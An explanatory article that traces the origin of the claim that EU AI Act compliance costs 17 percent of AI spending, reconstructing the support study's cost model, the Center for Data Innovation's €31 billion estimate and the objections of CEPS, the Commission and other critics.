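# The claim that complying with the EU AI Act costs 17 percent of AI spending

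## What did the 17 percent originally measure?

The claim that the EU's AI Act costs companies 17 percent of their AI spending goes back to *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank in Washington. The European Commission proposed the Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, three months before the report came out, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Mueller wrote that the law would add 17 percent overhead to all AI spending and cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

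The 17 percent is an estimate of what it would cost to meet the Act's main requirements, as a share of the cost of developing the AI they cover, for a developer that did none of the required work already. The original study assumed that the requirements would cover only about a tenth of AI investment, and its total compliance costs for the EU in 2025 come to roughly 1 to 2 percent of all AI investment.

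### The proposal and the two documents behind it

The law began as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A company's obligations under the law depend on how risky its use of AI is. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists four levels of risk. The law bans practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets credit, and AI safety components in products such as surgical robots. Limited-risk systems have disclosure requirements. For example, people who talk to a chatbot have to know that it is one. All other uses pose minimal or no risk.

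The expensive requirements attach to the high-risk level alone. Businesses whose AI falls outside it "would not have to incur any costs", according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021). (The high-risk rules have since met a delay, which banks welcomed, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.)

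The European Commission publishes an impact assessment alongside a major proposal. This staff document weighs the case for acting and compares what the possible options would cost and achieve. The options in its *Impact Assessment* (2021) ranged from a voluntary label, through separate rules for particular uses, to mandatory requirements for every AI system. The Commission chose mandatory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

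The 17 percent comes from a different document, the support study that the Commission ordered to inform the impact assessment. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the risks of AI, compared other countries' policies, reviewed the replies to a public consultation and, in the last part, estimated the cost of compliance. The researchers worked at CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, and at the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The Commission published their study with a notice that "it reflects the views only of the authors".

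The two documents are easy to confuse, but they contain different percentages. The Commission started from the support study's figures and arrived at 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI, partly by leaving out some categories of cost. For this reason, Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, insisted on treating the two as separate sources.

### From five requirements to €29,277

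Renda and colleagues used the Standard Cost Model, a method that governments across Europe use to price the work a new rule creates. The cost of each task the rule requires is the estimated time it takes multiplied by an hourly wage. They chose the German government's version, which has standard tables of minutes for common office tasks (filling in forms, checking data, holding internal meetings) at different levels of difficulty. For the wage, they used €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector.

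The five requirements came from the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, a policy paper that preceded the proposal. Where a requirement's demands could not be measured in minutes of office work alone, the estimate also included outside purchases or part of an employee's yearly salary.

| Requirement | Minutes of work | Labour at €32 an hour | Purchases | Staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | – | – | €2,763 |
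| Documents and records | 2,231 | €1,190 | – | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information | 6,800 | €3,627 | – | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €500 | €6,400 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €5,000 | €3,200 | €10,733 |
| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €5,500 | €12,800 | €29,277 |

The estimated cost of meeting the training data requirement is all labour, about 86 hours. The largest share, 28 hours, is for testing the system in proportion to its risks, and another 16 are for deciding whether a data-driven system suits the purpose. Providing information takes longer, 113 hours, because it includes 30 hours for answering queries as well as time for writing the instructions and describing the risks. The estimate for documents and records adds a twentieth of a data officer's year.

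Human oversight did not fit the standard tables well. It can range from a stop button in a driverless car to an official who reviews every refusal of a benefit, and there was no way to know how many existing systems already had enough of it. The estimate therefore assumes a package of a tenth of an experienced data scientist's year, €500 of software and some staff training. Robustness and accuracy, the most expensive of the five requirements, includes €5,000 for outside specialists to test the system's security and another twentieth of a data scientist's year.

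The five totals add up to €29,277. The authors set this against a reference value of €170,000 for AI development:

€29,277 ÷ €170,000 = 17.22 percent

By type of cost, the largest part of the same €29,277 is €12,800 (44 percent) for a fifth of a full-time employee. The rest is €10,977 for labour (343 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time), €5,000 for security testing and €500 for software or data (one table lists it as software, another as data).

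The 17.22 percent excludes fees for external lawyers and consultants, which were thought to vary too much from firm to firm. It also excludes the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements before it goes on sale, which the study priced separately. At this stage the study subtracted nothing for work that firms would do anyway, so the figure describes a firm that has done nothing yet to meet any of the five requirements.

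The European Commission reached its lower figure from the same five rows, which it treated as a theoretical maximum. It excluded robustness and accuracy because a company has to make sure its product works whatever the law requires, and human oversight because that cost falls mostly on a system's user rather than its supplier. Those two rows make up 63 percent of the €29,277, so excluding them accounts for most of the gap between the two documents' figures. The other three rows come to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000 and cut by about a third to account for things firms would do anyway. That left €6,000 to €7,000, or "roughly 4-5%" of €170,000, though the correct range is 3.5 to 4.1 percent.

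### Why the authors used a "unit"

Renda and colleagues found that a custom-built AI system could cost from about €5,000 to €250,000, and they picked $200,000, or €170,000, as a reference figure, not as the price of a particular system. They defined an AI unit as €170,000 worth of AI development, so a system that costs less is a fraction of a unit and one that costs more is over one unit.

The study estimated the compliance cost for the whole economy from forecasts of AI spending. If compliance costs a fixed share of development, that share can be applied directly to total spending, without knowing how many systems there are or how large each one is. The estimated cost automatically rises for bigger and more complex systems. For this reason, the study described the exact value of a unit as "of secondary importance". It asked industry experts to judge the costs relative to a €170,000 project,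 and expected the total to come out the same if they had judged against a different value.

The study illustrates the idea with an imaginary market. One developer makes a system and sells it to three companies at €50,000 each. A second builds a custom system for €190,000, and a third builds a very advanced one for €340,000. Customers have spent €680,000 in total, which is four AI units. Only three developers go through compliance, but the third counts as two units because a more advanced system "demands more costly compliance procedures". At 17.22 percent, the three developers would pay about €117,000 in total, and the third would pay half of that.

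"Cost per system" is thus only a rough description of the €29,277, although the study sometimes refers to "a single AI product". The figure applies to a system that costs €170,000 to develop. The same method gives €293,000 for a system that costs €1.7 million, and for one that costs €17,000 it gives €2,928, enough for about 91 hours of work. It is doubtful that real compliance costs are proportional to development costs, and this assumption is one of several weaknesses in the study's inputs.

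The study describes the €29,277 as an annual cost, and the part-time salaries in it are yearly. Its projections, however, apply that cost only once to each unit of AI that the market pays for in a given year, even if the system stays in use for five years.

### From one unit to the whole EU

The projection multiplies the cost of a unit by the number of units:

total cost = (value of the European AI market ÷ €170,000) × cost per AI unit

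To estimate the market's value, Renda and colleagues used two commercial forecasts of worldwide AI investment, one with fast growth and one with slow growth, and assumed that the EU would account for 22 percent. They considered the fast-growth forecast more likely. Under that forecast, the EU would invest €66.3 billion in AI in 2025, or about 390,000 units. That number leads to four totals, depending on assumptions about the law and the firms. The last column compares each total with the full €66.3 billion.

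| What the total includes | EU cost in 2025 | Share of all EU AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| All AI covered, firms start from zero | €11.4 billion | 17.2 percent |
| All AI covered, after the business-as-usual factor | €7.3 billion | 11.0 percent |
| 10 percent of AI covered, after the business-as-usual factor | €726 million | 1.1 percent |
| The same, plus conformity assessment | €1.45 billion | 2.2 percent |

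The first total applies the 17.22 percent to all AI spending. It is correct only if the law covers every AI system in Europe and no firm already does any of what the law requires.

The step to €7.3 billion relaxes the second condition. The business-as-usual factor is a deduction for things the law requires that firms would do anyway, for instance because they already comply with the EU's data protection rules. The authors had no direct measurements of this, so they estimated it from how much each sector works with data. They assumed that the IT industry was the best prepared and would avoid half the cost, and that other sectors would avoid proportionally less. Transport, for example, has about a ninth of the IT industry's data intensity, so it starts out avoiding 5.6 percent. The authors also assumed that the less prepared sectors would catch up year by year as they learned the rules. The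 average deduction therefore grows from 9 percent in 2020 to 36 percent in 2025. By then, the cost of a unit has fallen from €29,277 to €18,629, which is 11 percent of the unit's value.

Coverage, the share of AI investment that falls under the Act's main requirements, makes by far the largest difference. The paper assumed that 10 percent of AI systems would be high-risk and that these would cost the same to develop as any others, which reduces €7.3 billion to €726 million. It said that the true share was unknown and would depend on how the law defined high risk. Companies might also respond by investing in AI that the law does not cover. The European Commission gave a range of 5 to 15 percent and could not be more precise because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

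Conformity assessment then adds an average of €18,660 per high-risk unit, almost exactly as much as the compliance work itself. The authors assumed that an outside body would examine every unit. In 70 percent of cases, existing product law would already require such a check, and adding the AI to it would cost €16,800. In the other 30 percent, the check would be new and cost €23,000. The European Commission expected verification to cost only about €100 million in total, because under its proposal most providers of high-risk systems would carry out the check themselves.

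Even with low coverage, the law can be expensive for the firms it reaches. On the support study's assumptions, a developer of high-risk AI would face costs of about 22 percent of a unit's value in 2025, with 11 percent for compliance and another 11 for conformity assessment. That is more than the well-known 17 percent, and it excludes the cost of a quality management system, the documented procedures for keeping products compliant that providers of high-risk systems must have. Renda and colleagues put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm that has to build a system from scratch and take a first product through assessment, plus €71,400 a year, and left it out of the totals for the economy.

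The study includes totals at 100 percent coverage because the Commission was still considering whether to regulate all AI or only high-risk AI, and the study was designed from the outset to estimate the cost of each option. The €11.4 billion and €7.3 billion totals are for regulating all AI, which the Commission decided against. For a law that covers only high-risk systems, the study presented the compliance cost at 10 percent coverage as its result. This was €726 million for the EU in 2025, or €347 million if the market followed the slower forecast. Adding the cost of conformity assessment to the €726 million gives the €1.45 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which responded to the CDI report, pointed to the 10 percent figures again.

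The study's own conclusion was less careful. It opens by putting the compliance cost of the proposed regulation at "roughly 17% of total AI investment cost", without mentioning coverage. The next sentence gives the totals for high-risk systems alone, €131 million to €345 million for the EU in 2022, or about 1.6 percent of the study's forecast for AI investment that year.

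## How did it become a claim about all AI spending?

### The sentence in the support study

The misreading began with the loosely worded sentence in the support study's conclusion. Thirty-two pages earlier, in the chapter on costs, Renda and colleagues had put the cost of compliance at 17.22 percent "of the value of a reference AI unit". The conclusion instead refers to "total AI investment cost", which sounds like everything companies spend on AI.

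The authors almost certainly still meant a share of one unit's cost. In the same paragraph they put conformity assessment at "another 13.5% of AI investment cost", which is €23,000, the price of a new check for one unit, divided by €170,000. As a share of all AI investment, 13.5 percent would be €8.9 billion for the EU in 2025, about twelve times the cost of checking high-risk systems under the study's assumptions. The authors were careless with this ratio elsewhere too. They correctly describe it in the executive summary as a share of development cost, but in the chapter on conformity assessment they call it a share "of the compliance costs".

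The study's own conclusion is worded loosely enough to be read as a claim about all AI spending, which contributed to the misreading. The executive summary would have been safer to quote because it gives the cost of one unit in euros and the totals at 10 percent coverage, and leaves out the 17 percent figure.

The misreading also predates the CDI report. In April 2021 DataGuidance, a news service on data regulation, published a short notice about the study under a headline that put compliance at "17% of total AI investment costs". The text was closer to the original, giving a cost of about €30,000 for "an average AI product". But it then equated this with 17 percent of total AI investment cost and did not mention that, according to the study, the requirements would cover only a tenth of AI.

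### What the CDI report claimed

In the CDI report, published on July 25, 2021, Mueller attributed the 17 percent to the Commission's impact assessment, although it came from the support study. CEPS pointed out that the page numbers Mueller cited do not exist in the impact assessment. The mistake made the claim look stronger than it was, because the Commission itself seemed to have admitted the 17 percent cost. The Commission's actual figure was 4 to 5 percent of investment in high-risk AI.

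Mueller's wording also went further than the study's. The study's conclusion was ambiguous about what the 17 percent was a share of. In the passage that CEPS quoted, Mueller resolved the ambiguity incorrectly by claiming that the Act "will cause an additional 17% of overhead on all AI spending".

The other claims are in Mueller's press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. Compliance would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion in total over five years. These costs would deter investment in AI, reducing it by "almost 20 percent". Lower productivity growth and a brain drain of entrepreneurs would add to the harm, and were not included in the €31 billion. Mueller contrasted these effects with the Commission's target for 75 percent of European businesses to use AI by the end of the decade. At the time, only about 7 percent of non-financial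 businesses were using it.

The press release describes the Act as a law "that would apply to any product that uses AI". That is a defensible description of the law's scope, but the expensive requirements apply only to high-risk systems. Mueller explained this distinction in the next sentence of the press release, but the total doesn't reflect it.

### Where the €31 billion probably comes from

CEPS found no clear explanation of the calculation in the CDI report and had to guess that Mueller had multiplied 17 percent by all AI investment. The support study's tables back up the guess. One of them gives the annual compliance cost for the EU if the law covers all AI and firms start from zero. Under the fast-growth forecast, the costs from 2021 to 2025 are, in millions of euros:

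2,661 + 3,829 + 5,510 + 7,929 + 11,410 = 31,339

That is €31.3 billion. Using a rounded figure of 17 percent, the share of the €182 billion in EU investment forecast in the study for those years is €30.9 billion, which also rounds to €31 billion.

One number does not fit this reconstruction. The same row gives €11.4 billion for 2025, but Mueller's figure is €10.9 billion. Using 17 percent instead of 17.22 only lowers the €11.4 billion to €11.3 billion. Mueller may have used another input for that year, because ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which CDI is part of, wrote that the estimate drew on the impact assessment "and further analyses". Still, the five-year totals are so close that the match is unlikely to be chance. A Commission official quoted by Tech Monitor, a technology news site, also described the method as multiplying the percentage by all AI investment.

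The study's tables contain several other totals that Mueller could have used. Added up over the same five years, they are:

| What the total assumes | Fast-growth forecast | Slow-growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All AI covered, firms start from zero | €31.3 billion | €13.6 billion |
| All AI covered, after the business-as-usual factor | €24.2 billion | €10.4 billion |
| 10 percent of AI covered, after the business-as-usual factor | €2.4 billion | €1.0 billion |

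The €31 billion matches the highest of the six totals. It is 13 times the €2.4 billion total for a law that covers only high-risk AI under the same forecast. This comparison is a little unfair to Mueller, because none of the totals include conformity assessment, which would add about €2 billion to the €2.4 billion at the study's average price per assessment. The CDI figure would then be about seven times too high by the study's own assumptions.

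The €31 billion total is also too high by Mueller's figures. According to CEPS, the CDI report estimated that about 35 percent of sectors, by value, fall into the high-risk category. If 35 percent of AI investment had to meet the requirements, the five-year total would be about €11 billion, even with no deduction for work that firms already do. The total reaches €31 billion only if the requirements also apply to the other 65 percent.

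The total also starts too early. It includes €2.7 billion for 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. Renda and colleagues assumed the law would take effect in 2022, and Tech Monitor thought the EU was unlikely to enact it before 2023.

### Why a 17 percent cost is not a 17 percent fall in investment

The 17 percent figure is easy to confuse with the claim that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent, because the numbers are so close. The 17 percent is an addition to the cost of a project, whereas investment would fall only if companies responded to that cost by doing less.

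Suppose a company planned to spend €170,000 on an AI system and now faces €29,277 in compliance costs. It has at least three options:

- It can pay for both. Its total spending rises by 17 percent, and it invests as much in AI development as before.
- It can keep its budget at €170,000 and build a smaller system, with compliance costs that shrink in proportion. That leaves about €145,000 for development, a cut of 14.7 percent.
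- It can drop the project, and its investment falls by 100 percent.

How far total investment falls depends on how many companies choose each option, which the 17 percent figure doesn't measure. For a 17 percent rise in cost to reduce investment by 20 percent, companies would have to cut their investment by about 1.2 percent for every 1 percent of added cost. They might, but that assumption about behaviour needs its own evidence. The fall also depends heavily on how much AI the law covers. If only high-risk AI is covered, the study's assumptions imply an average cost of 2.2 percent for 2025, including conformity assessment. With the same sensitivity, that would reduce total AI investment by about 2.6 percent.

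The law could plausibly deter some investment in high-risk AI. Some of the people Renda and colleagues interviewed said they might avoid making regulated AI systems. But that money could go to AI that the law barely regulates, so total AI investment might not fall.

The two headline claims are also hard to combine, because investment that companies abandon has no compliance cost. If the reconstruction is right, the €31 billion figure is based on companies investing everything the forecast predicts. If they invested a fifth less throughout, the compliance cost would also fall by a fifth, to about €25 billion.

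Press coverage blurred the difference further. Tech Monitor reported that the rules would reduce European AI investment "by 20%, or €10.9bn" by 2025, but in the press release €10.9 billion is the yearly cost of compliance. 20% of the study's five-year investment forecast would be €36 billion.

### The press coverage and the question of funding

CNBC covered the report within a day and converted the total into dollars. The extract in ITIF's *Europe's Proposed A.I. Law Could Cost Its Economy $36 Billion* (2021) opens with the five-year cost. CEPS later cited the headline as one of the "numerous headlines" that the CDI report had caused. Newsio (2021) reposted the story, including the figure of €10.9 billion a year. PYMNTS, a news site for the payments industry, repeated the $36 billion figure and the report's warning of a "chilling effect" on investment.

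These headlines gave the cost in billions of dollars instead of as a percentage, which made the error harder to notice. Readers may wonder what "17 percent" is a percentage of, but "$36 billion" doesn't prompt them to ask, even though most of that amount depends on the answer.

Other coverage was hostile. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) dismissed the report as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" without identifying the mistake. It focused more on who was behind the report, listing ITIF board members who worked for Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Oracle and Qualcomm, among others. CDI and ITIF both describe themselves as nonpartisan, but Tech Monitor called ITIF "pro-industry", and Haataja and Bryson called CDI "a high-profile US lobbyist".

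The board list is good evidence of ties to companies that the Act would regulate. It does not show who paid for the report, and The Next Web gave no funding figures. The ties are a reason to check the calculation, but they do not prove it right or wrong. The €31 billion figure is wrong for a law aimed at high-risk AI, whoever published it, and it seems to come from a table in a study that the Commission ordered.

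### Repetition after the criticism

By September, Mueller was describing the dispute in a way that was consistent with the study. "The debate rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk", he said in an article excerpted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). On that view, the €31 billion is what the law would cost if every AI system were deemed high risk.

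CDI kept using the number anyway. In December, *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) repeated that the Act would cost "upwards of €30B over the next five years". The paper now cited the support study by name, but still presented it as the Commission's own work. It also defended the figure with a new argument, that the proposal's definition of AI would cover very ordinary tools because it included logic-based and statistical software. An Excel macro that a school used to check whether applicants lived in its catchment area would count as high-risk AI, because it helped to decide who got a place. So would a recruitment website that warned applicants when they lacked a required licence.

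This is a reasonable criticism of the draft definition, and if it was right, the law would have covered more software than the Commission expected. But it does not support the €31 billion figure, because the investment forecasts behind that figure are for the AI market and are unlikely to include a school's Excel macro. Counting such tools would require new estimates of how much is spent on them and how much compliance would cost for a tool made in an afternoon. All five examples in the report also come from areas on the Act's high-risk list, such as education, recruitment and finance. They suggest that the law would have covered more software in those areas, but not that it would have covered AI used for anything else.

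Barczentewicz and Mueller made one argument that does apply to all AI. They wrote that any prudent company would have to study the Act and prepare in case the high-risk list grew. Companies outside the high-risk category would therefore have real costs, but mostly for reading and planning, which are a small part of what the 17 percent figure covers.

The Commission's proposal listed particular uses of AI as high-risk, such as software that scores exams, and not whole sectors such as education. CDI's 35 percent rests on the idea that whole sectors are high-risk, and that idea has also lasted. Heather (2025) warned in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership* that "labeling entire sectors as high-risk" would have significant repercussions for companies that use AI. He was testifying to a US House subcommittee for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

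The €31 billion figure reappeared in March 2026 in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion piece for The Parliament Magazine by the head of DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association. The piece argued for postponing the Act's deadlines and for lighter rules on AI in machinery and medical devices. The figure appears only in the headline, which an editor may have written, and is given without a source or time period. The text says that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 percent and take up to 40 percent of a small firm's profits.

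All three numbers match CDI's 2021 press release, including the 40 percent, which Mueller had calculated for a small business with one high-risk product. The article's four references do not include CDI. The first reference is the support study, but a reader can get the €31 billion from it only by adding up the row for a law that covers all AI. The numbers most likely come from CDI, either directly or through someone who repeated them, although the article does not establish this.

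Bonefeld-Dahl also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of the cost of complying with the Act, which is €3.3 billion a year. At that rate, it would take more than nine years to reach the €31 billion in the headline. (The support study has the same €3.3 billion as its high estimate for the entire world in 2025, with 10 percent of AI covered, though this may be a coincidence.) CDI's €31 billion was a forecast for 2021 to 2025. Those five years were over when the article came out, and the high-risk rules had not applied in any of them.

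## What did the critics say, and do their objections hold?

The European Commission rejected the CDI report within three days, in a statement to Tech Monitor. Haataja and Bryson published their analysis of the Act's costs in August 2021, and CEPS published a rebuttal on September 24. The Commission was defending its own proposal, and CEPS was defending its own study. Haataja and Bryson also criticised the CDI report, but most of their paper explains and critiques the Commission's analysis.

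### Does the law cover all AI?

The Commission mainly objected that Mueller had multiplied the percentage by all AI investment, although the expensive requirements apply only to high-risk AI. CEPS made the same point, citing Article 6 of the proposal and its annexes, which set out where the main requirements apply.

Mueller replied that the assumed high-risk share of 10 percent was arbitrary, and that the high-risk sectors made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. Mueller also argued that the share would probably grow, because the definitions were vague and regulators could extend the high-risk list, and later said that the whole debate depended on this share.

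Critics were right that the 10 percent estimate for the share of AI systems that are high-risk was arbitrary. CEPS defended it as consistent with the European Commission's range of 5 to 15 percent, but the Commission had not based its range on a count of systems either. It reasoned that the share had to be small because high-risk uses were exceptional. Both figures were guesses, so their agreement doesn't show that either is correct. Better evidence on the share came only later.

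None of this justifies the €31 billion figure, which would be too high even if the share were 35 percent. Expecting the list to grow is a reason to calculate a higher scenario alongside the 10 percent one, but not to assume that it will eventually include everything. The objection holds, and it explains most of the error.

### Are whole sectors high-risk?

The 35 percent figure also has problems. In the calculation, as CEPS quoted it, Mueller added up the value of education, finance and insurance, health, IT, technical and scientific activities, social work, and critical infrastructure, which came to about €3.4 trillion. CEPS and the Commission both objected that the proposal lists particular uses of AI within such areas rather than entire areas.

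Two of Mueller's seven sectors, IT and technical activities, are hard to find in the proposal. Mueller's introduction to the CDI report listed the high-risk areas as critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control and justice. Including the two sectors makes a large difference under the weights that Renda and colleagues used to divide costs between sectors, which combine a sector's size with how many of its firms use AI. If water and electricity supply stand in for critical infrastructure, Mueller's seven sectors have 40 percent of the total weight in 2025. Without IT and technical activities, they have 26 percent.

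The bigger overcount comes from treating all AI within a sector as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that under the proposal, AI in education is high-risk only if it assesses students or determines who gets access to education. Suppose a university buys €1.7 million worth of AI, or ten AI units. One ranks applicants, another marks exams, and the other eight plan timetables, control the heating, translate web pages and answer questions about library hours. At €29,277 per unit, compliance would cost about €293,000 if all ten were high-risk. Under the proposal only the first two are, so the cost is about €58,600. The split is invented, but counting the whole sector would overstate the cost for any university that uses AI for more than admissions and grading.

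CDI's best defence is that the draft defines AI so broadly that even a school's admissions macro could be high-risk. But that example supports the critics' reading of the list, because the macro would be high-risk for what it decides, and a macro that worked out the school's lunch orders would not be. Barczentewicz and Mueller ignored this distinction in another example. They claimed that a bank's tool for finding customers' files would be high-risk because it "relates to access to financial services", but finding a file does not decide whether anyone gets a loan.

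Counting sectors also misses some high-risk AI. A carmaker that uses AI to sort CVs is using high-risk AI, but manufacturing is not one of Mueller's seven sectors. So 35 percent is not even a reliable upper limit. It measures the share of the economy in certain sectors, which is a poor guide to how much AI investment the law covers.

### Do firms already do some of the work?

CEPS's other objection to the €31 billion figure was that the full 17 percent applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements in its normal business. Cost assessments commonly deduct what firms do anyway, and CEPS thought it safe to assume that companies already did some of what the law required, such as making sure their systems were accurate. The Commission official made a similar argument about robustness and accuracy.

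Mueller told Tech Monitor in response that if companies do this work anyway, that "undermines the need for the law". The official replied that fundamental rights and safety could not depend on the good will of companies.

Both sides have a point. A requirement that every firm already meets costs nothing and achieves nothing, so the Commission cannot claim very low costs and very large improvements for the same requirement. But a law can be nearly free for careful companies and expensive for careless ones, with the improvement coming from the careless ones. That is enough to justify a deduction for what firms already do without making the law pointless. The Commission stretched the argument in its impact assessment by predicting that developers of high-risk AI would take above-average precautions in any case, because part of the public was sceptical or hostile. If public pressure already leads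 developers to take those precautions, the law has less to add.

The objection is correct, but it matters much less than coverage. The study's deduction starts small, so compliance would still cost 15.5 percent of a unit's value in 2022 and 13.7 percent in 2024. From 2021 to 2025, the deduction lowers the total by less than a quarter, from €31.3 billion to €24.2 billion.

### What the five-year total should have been

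Reducing coverage to 10 percent lowers the €24.2 billion to €2.4 billion, or 1.3 percent of AI investment in the study's fast-growth forecast for those years. A fair total should also include conformity assessment, because firms cannot sell a high-risk system without it. Including it raises the total to €4.4 billion, or 2.4 percent of AI investment.

The main dispute was over the share of AI that counts as high-risk, so the table shows how the total changes with that share. It keeps the study's other assumptions, including the deduction for work that firms do anyway.

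| Share of AI that is high-risk | Compliance, 2021–2025 | With conformity assessment | Share of all AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent (Commission's low estimate) | €1.2 billion | €2.2 billion | 1.2 percent |
| 10 percent (support study) | €2.4 billion | €4.4 billion | 2.4 percent |
| 15 percent (Commission's high estimate) | €3.6 billion | €6.6 billion | 3.6 percent |
| 35 percent (Mueller's sectors) | €8.5 billion | €15.5 billion | 8.5 percent |
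| 100 percent | €24.2 billion | €44.2 billion | 24.3 percent |

Even if all AI in Mueller's sectors were high-risk, the total would be half of €31 billion. The total would reach €31 billion only if about 70 percent of AI investment were high-risk. But the last row is well above the CDI figure, so Mueller did not pick the largest number the study's assumptions allow.

These totals include 2021, to match CDI's five years. Without that year, the €4.4 billion falls to €4.0 billion.

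### Does it matter which document Mueller cited?

Both CEPS and Haataja and Bryson objected that the CDI report confused the support study with the Commission's impact assessment. The Commission official made the same complaint. (Tech Monitor's account of it contains another mix-up, since it describes the support study as the work of the European Investment Bank.)

CDI could say in its defence that the impact assessment takes its cost estimates from the study's fourth chapter. But the wrong citation matters because the Commission's percentage was much lower. If Mueller had used the 4 to 5 percent in the document the report cited and still multiplied it by all AI investment, the five-year total would have been €7 billion to €9 billion.

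The Commission itself applied 4 to 5 percent to an investment of €65 billion for 2025, and estimated that a law covering all AI would cost about €3 billion. It took 5 to 15 percent of that for high-risk AI alone, which gave €100 million to €500 million. Where an outside body has to check a system, the Commission expected a review of the documents to cost €3,000 to €7,500 per product.

But the Commission's figures can't simply replace CDI's, because they leave out the costs of robustness, human oversight and setting up a quality management system. The Commission assumed that the relevant firms already had such a system.

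Leaving out robustness is reasonable, at least for competent firms. Leaving out human oversight makes sense in an estimate of what suppliers pay, and the Commission mentioned a separate cost to users of €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It makes less sense in an estimate for the whole economy, which should include what both suppliers and users pay. Including oversight raises the Commission's theoretical maximum from about €10,800 to €18,544 per unit, or from 6.3 to 10.9 percent of the unit's value. So the objection to CDI's citation holds, but €100 million to €500 million is too low an estimate of what the law would cost Europe.

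### Would a small firm pay €400,000?

CDI's claim about small firms is better sourced than its critics acknowledged. According to Mueller, a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits.

CEPS replied that its original numbers were "actually different", at €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. It guessed that CDI had added the two higher figures together. But CEPS overlooked a passage in its own study, where Renda and colleagues had done the same. Their chapter on costs estimates that a firm with 100 employees and no existing system would pay €264,400 to €401,450 to set one up, maintain it and have one product examined. The Commission official had acknowledged in July that the study contained this estimate, but called it a "truly exceptional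 case".

The estimate came from Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described what it would cost a 100-person company to bring one medical device to market. Renda and colleagues showed the numbers to a workshop, where six of the 11 respondents considered them the most realistic. The largest item is the quality management system, at €80,000 to €160,000. Audits by an outside body cost up to €65,100 for that system and €32,550 for a second system that protects information. Most of the yearly cost is the salary of an employee who keeps everything up to date.

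Mueller applied the figure to a smaller company than Cobbaert had in mind. According to Tech Monitor, CDI defined a small business as one with up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Renda and colleagues estimated costs for companies of that size separately, assuming that half of most costs were fixed and the other half grew with the number of staff.

| Firm | Cost in the first year, including one product |
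|---|---|
| 100 employees, no quality management system | €264,400 to €401,450 |
| 100 employees, existing system | €189,150 to €246,200 |
| 50 employees, no quality management system | €216,000 to €319,000 |
| 50 employees, existing system | €159,000 to €202,000 |

For a firm with 50 employees, the study's maximum is €319,000, so Mueller's figure is about a quarter too high. It also covers only one year. A 40 percent share of profits implies that the firm makes a profit of €1 million. From the second year on, maintenance would take €71,400, or about 7 percent of that profit, not counting the cost of any new products.

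The estimate also assumes that an outside body audits the firm and reviews its product. Under the proposal, most providers of high-risk AI would do their own checks. Without the outside audit and review, the maximum cost for a firm of 100 people falls from €401,450 to about €287,000, although the firm's own checks would take some staff time.

Mueller's press release overgeneralized the claim by applying it to a "typical" small or medium-sized firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. As CEPS pointed out, only providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system. A shop that buys software to sort job applications is not a provider, so it would not need one.

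The Commission exaggerated in the other direction when its official said that firms with a quality management system in place would have no additional costs. In the study, such firms still have to upgrade the system, train their staff, pay for audits and document the product. Even without the salary for maintenance, which the authors said these firms would be paying anyway, a company with 50 employees would pay €97,000 to €140,000 in the first year. The €400,000 figure comes from the study, but it is a worst case, and Mueller applied it to the wrong size of firm.

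### Do quality management costs belong in the total?

In an article excerpted by ITIF, Mueller said that the CDI figure took the cost of a quality management system into account. The €400,000 figure does include that cost, but the €31 billion figure appears not to, because it matches a row in the study's tables that leaves it out.

Still, Mueller had a good argument for including the cost of quality management. Commission staff said that including it would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have quality management in place. The impact assessment gives reasons for two groups. Product law requires a quality management system from makers of products that already need an outside check. Suppliers of facial recognition for public places presumably have one too, since no customer would risk its reputation on a product without proper quality control.

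This leaves out the firms most likely to need a new system. A start-up that makes software for marking exams or scoring loan applications belongs to neither group. It would check its own product but would still need a quality management system, and the Commission's totals include nothing for setting one up. Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have one already. They also reported that many companies that make only medical software were having to certify a system for the first time under the EU's new rules for medical devices. Barczentewicz and Mueller added that the Commission considered only existing businesses, while much of the promise of AI lies in companies that do not exist yet.

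CDI was right on this point, and the Commission's reason for the exclusion is weak. The effect of the exclusion depends on how many firms would start from scratch, which nobody had estimated. If there were 10,000 of them, setting up their systems and getting a first product approved would cost €1.9 billion to €3.3 billion, and maintenance would add about €0.7 billion a year. These costs could easily double the corrected total of €4.4 billion, but the result would still be far below €31 billion.

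### What about the benefits?

The Commission official also complained that CDI had ignored the advantages of regulation, such as legal certainty and greater public trust, which might encourage companies to invest. Mueller answered that there was "no evidence" a lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups.

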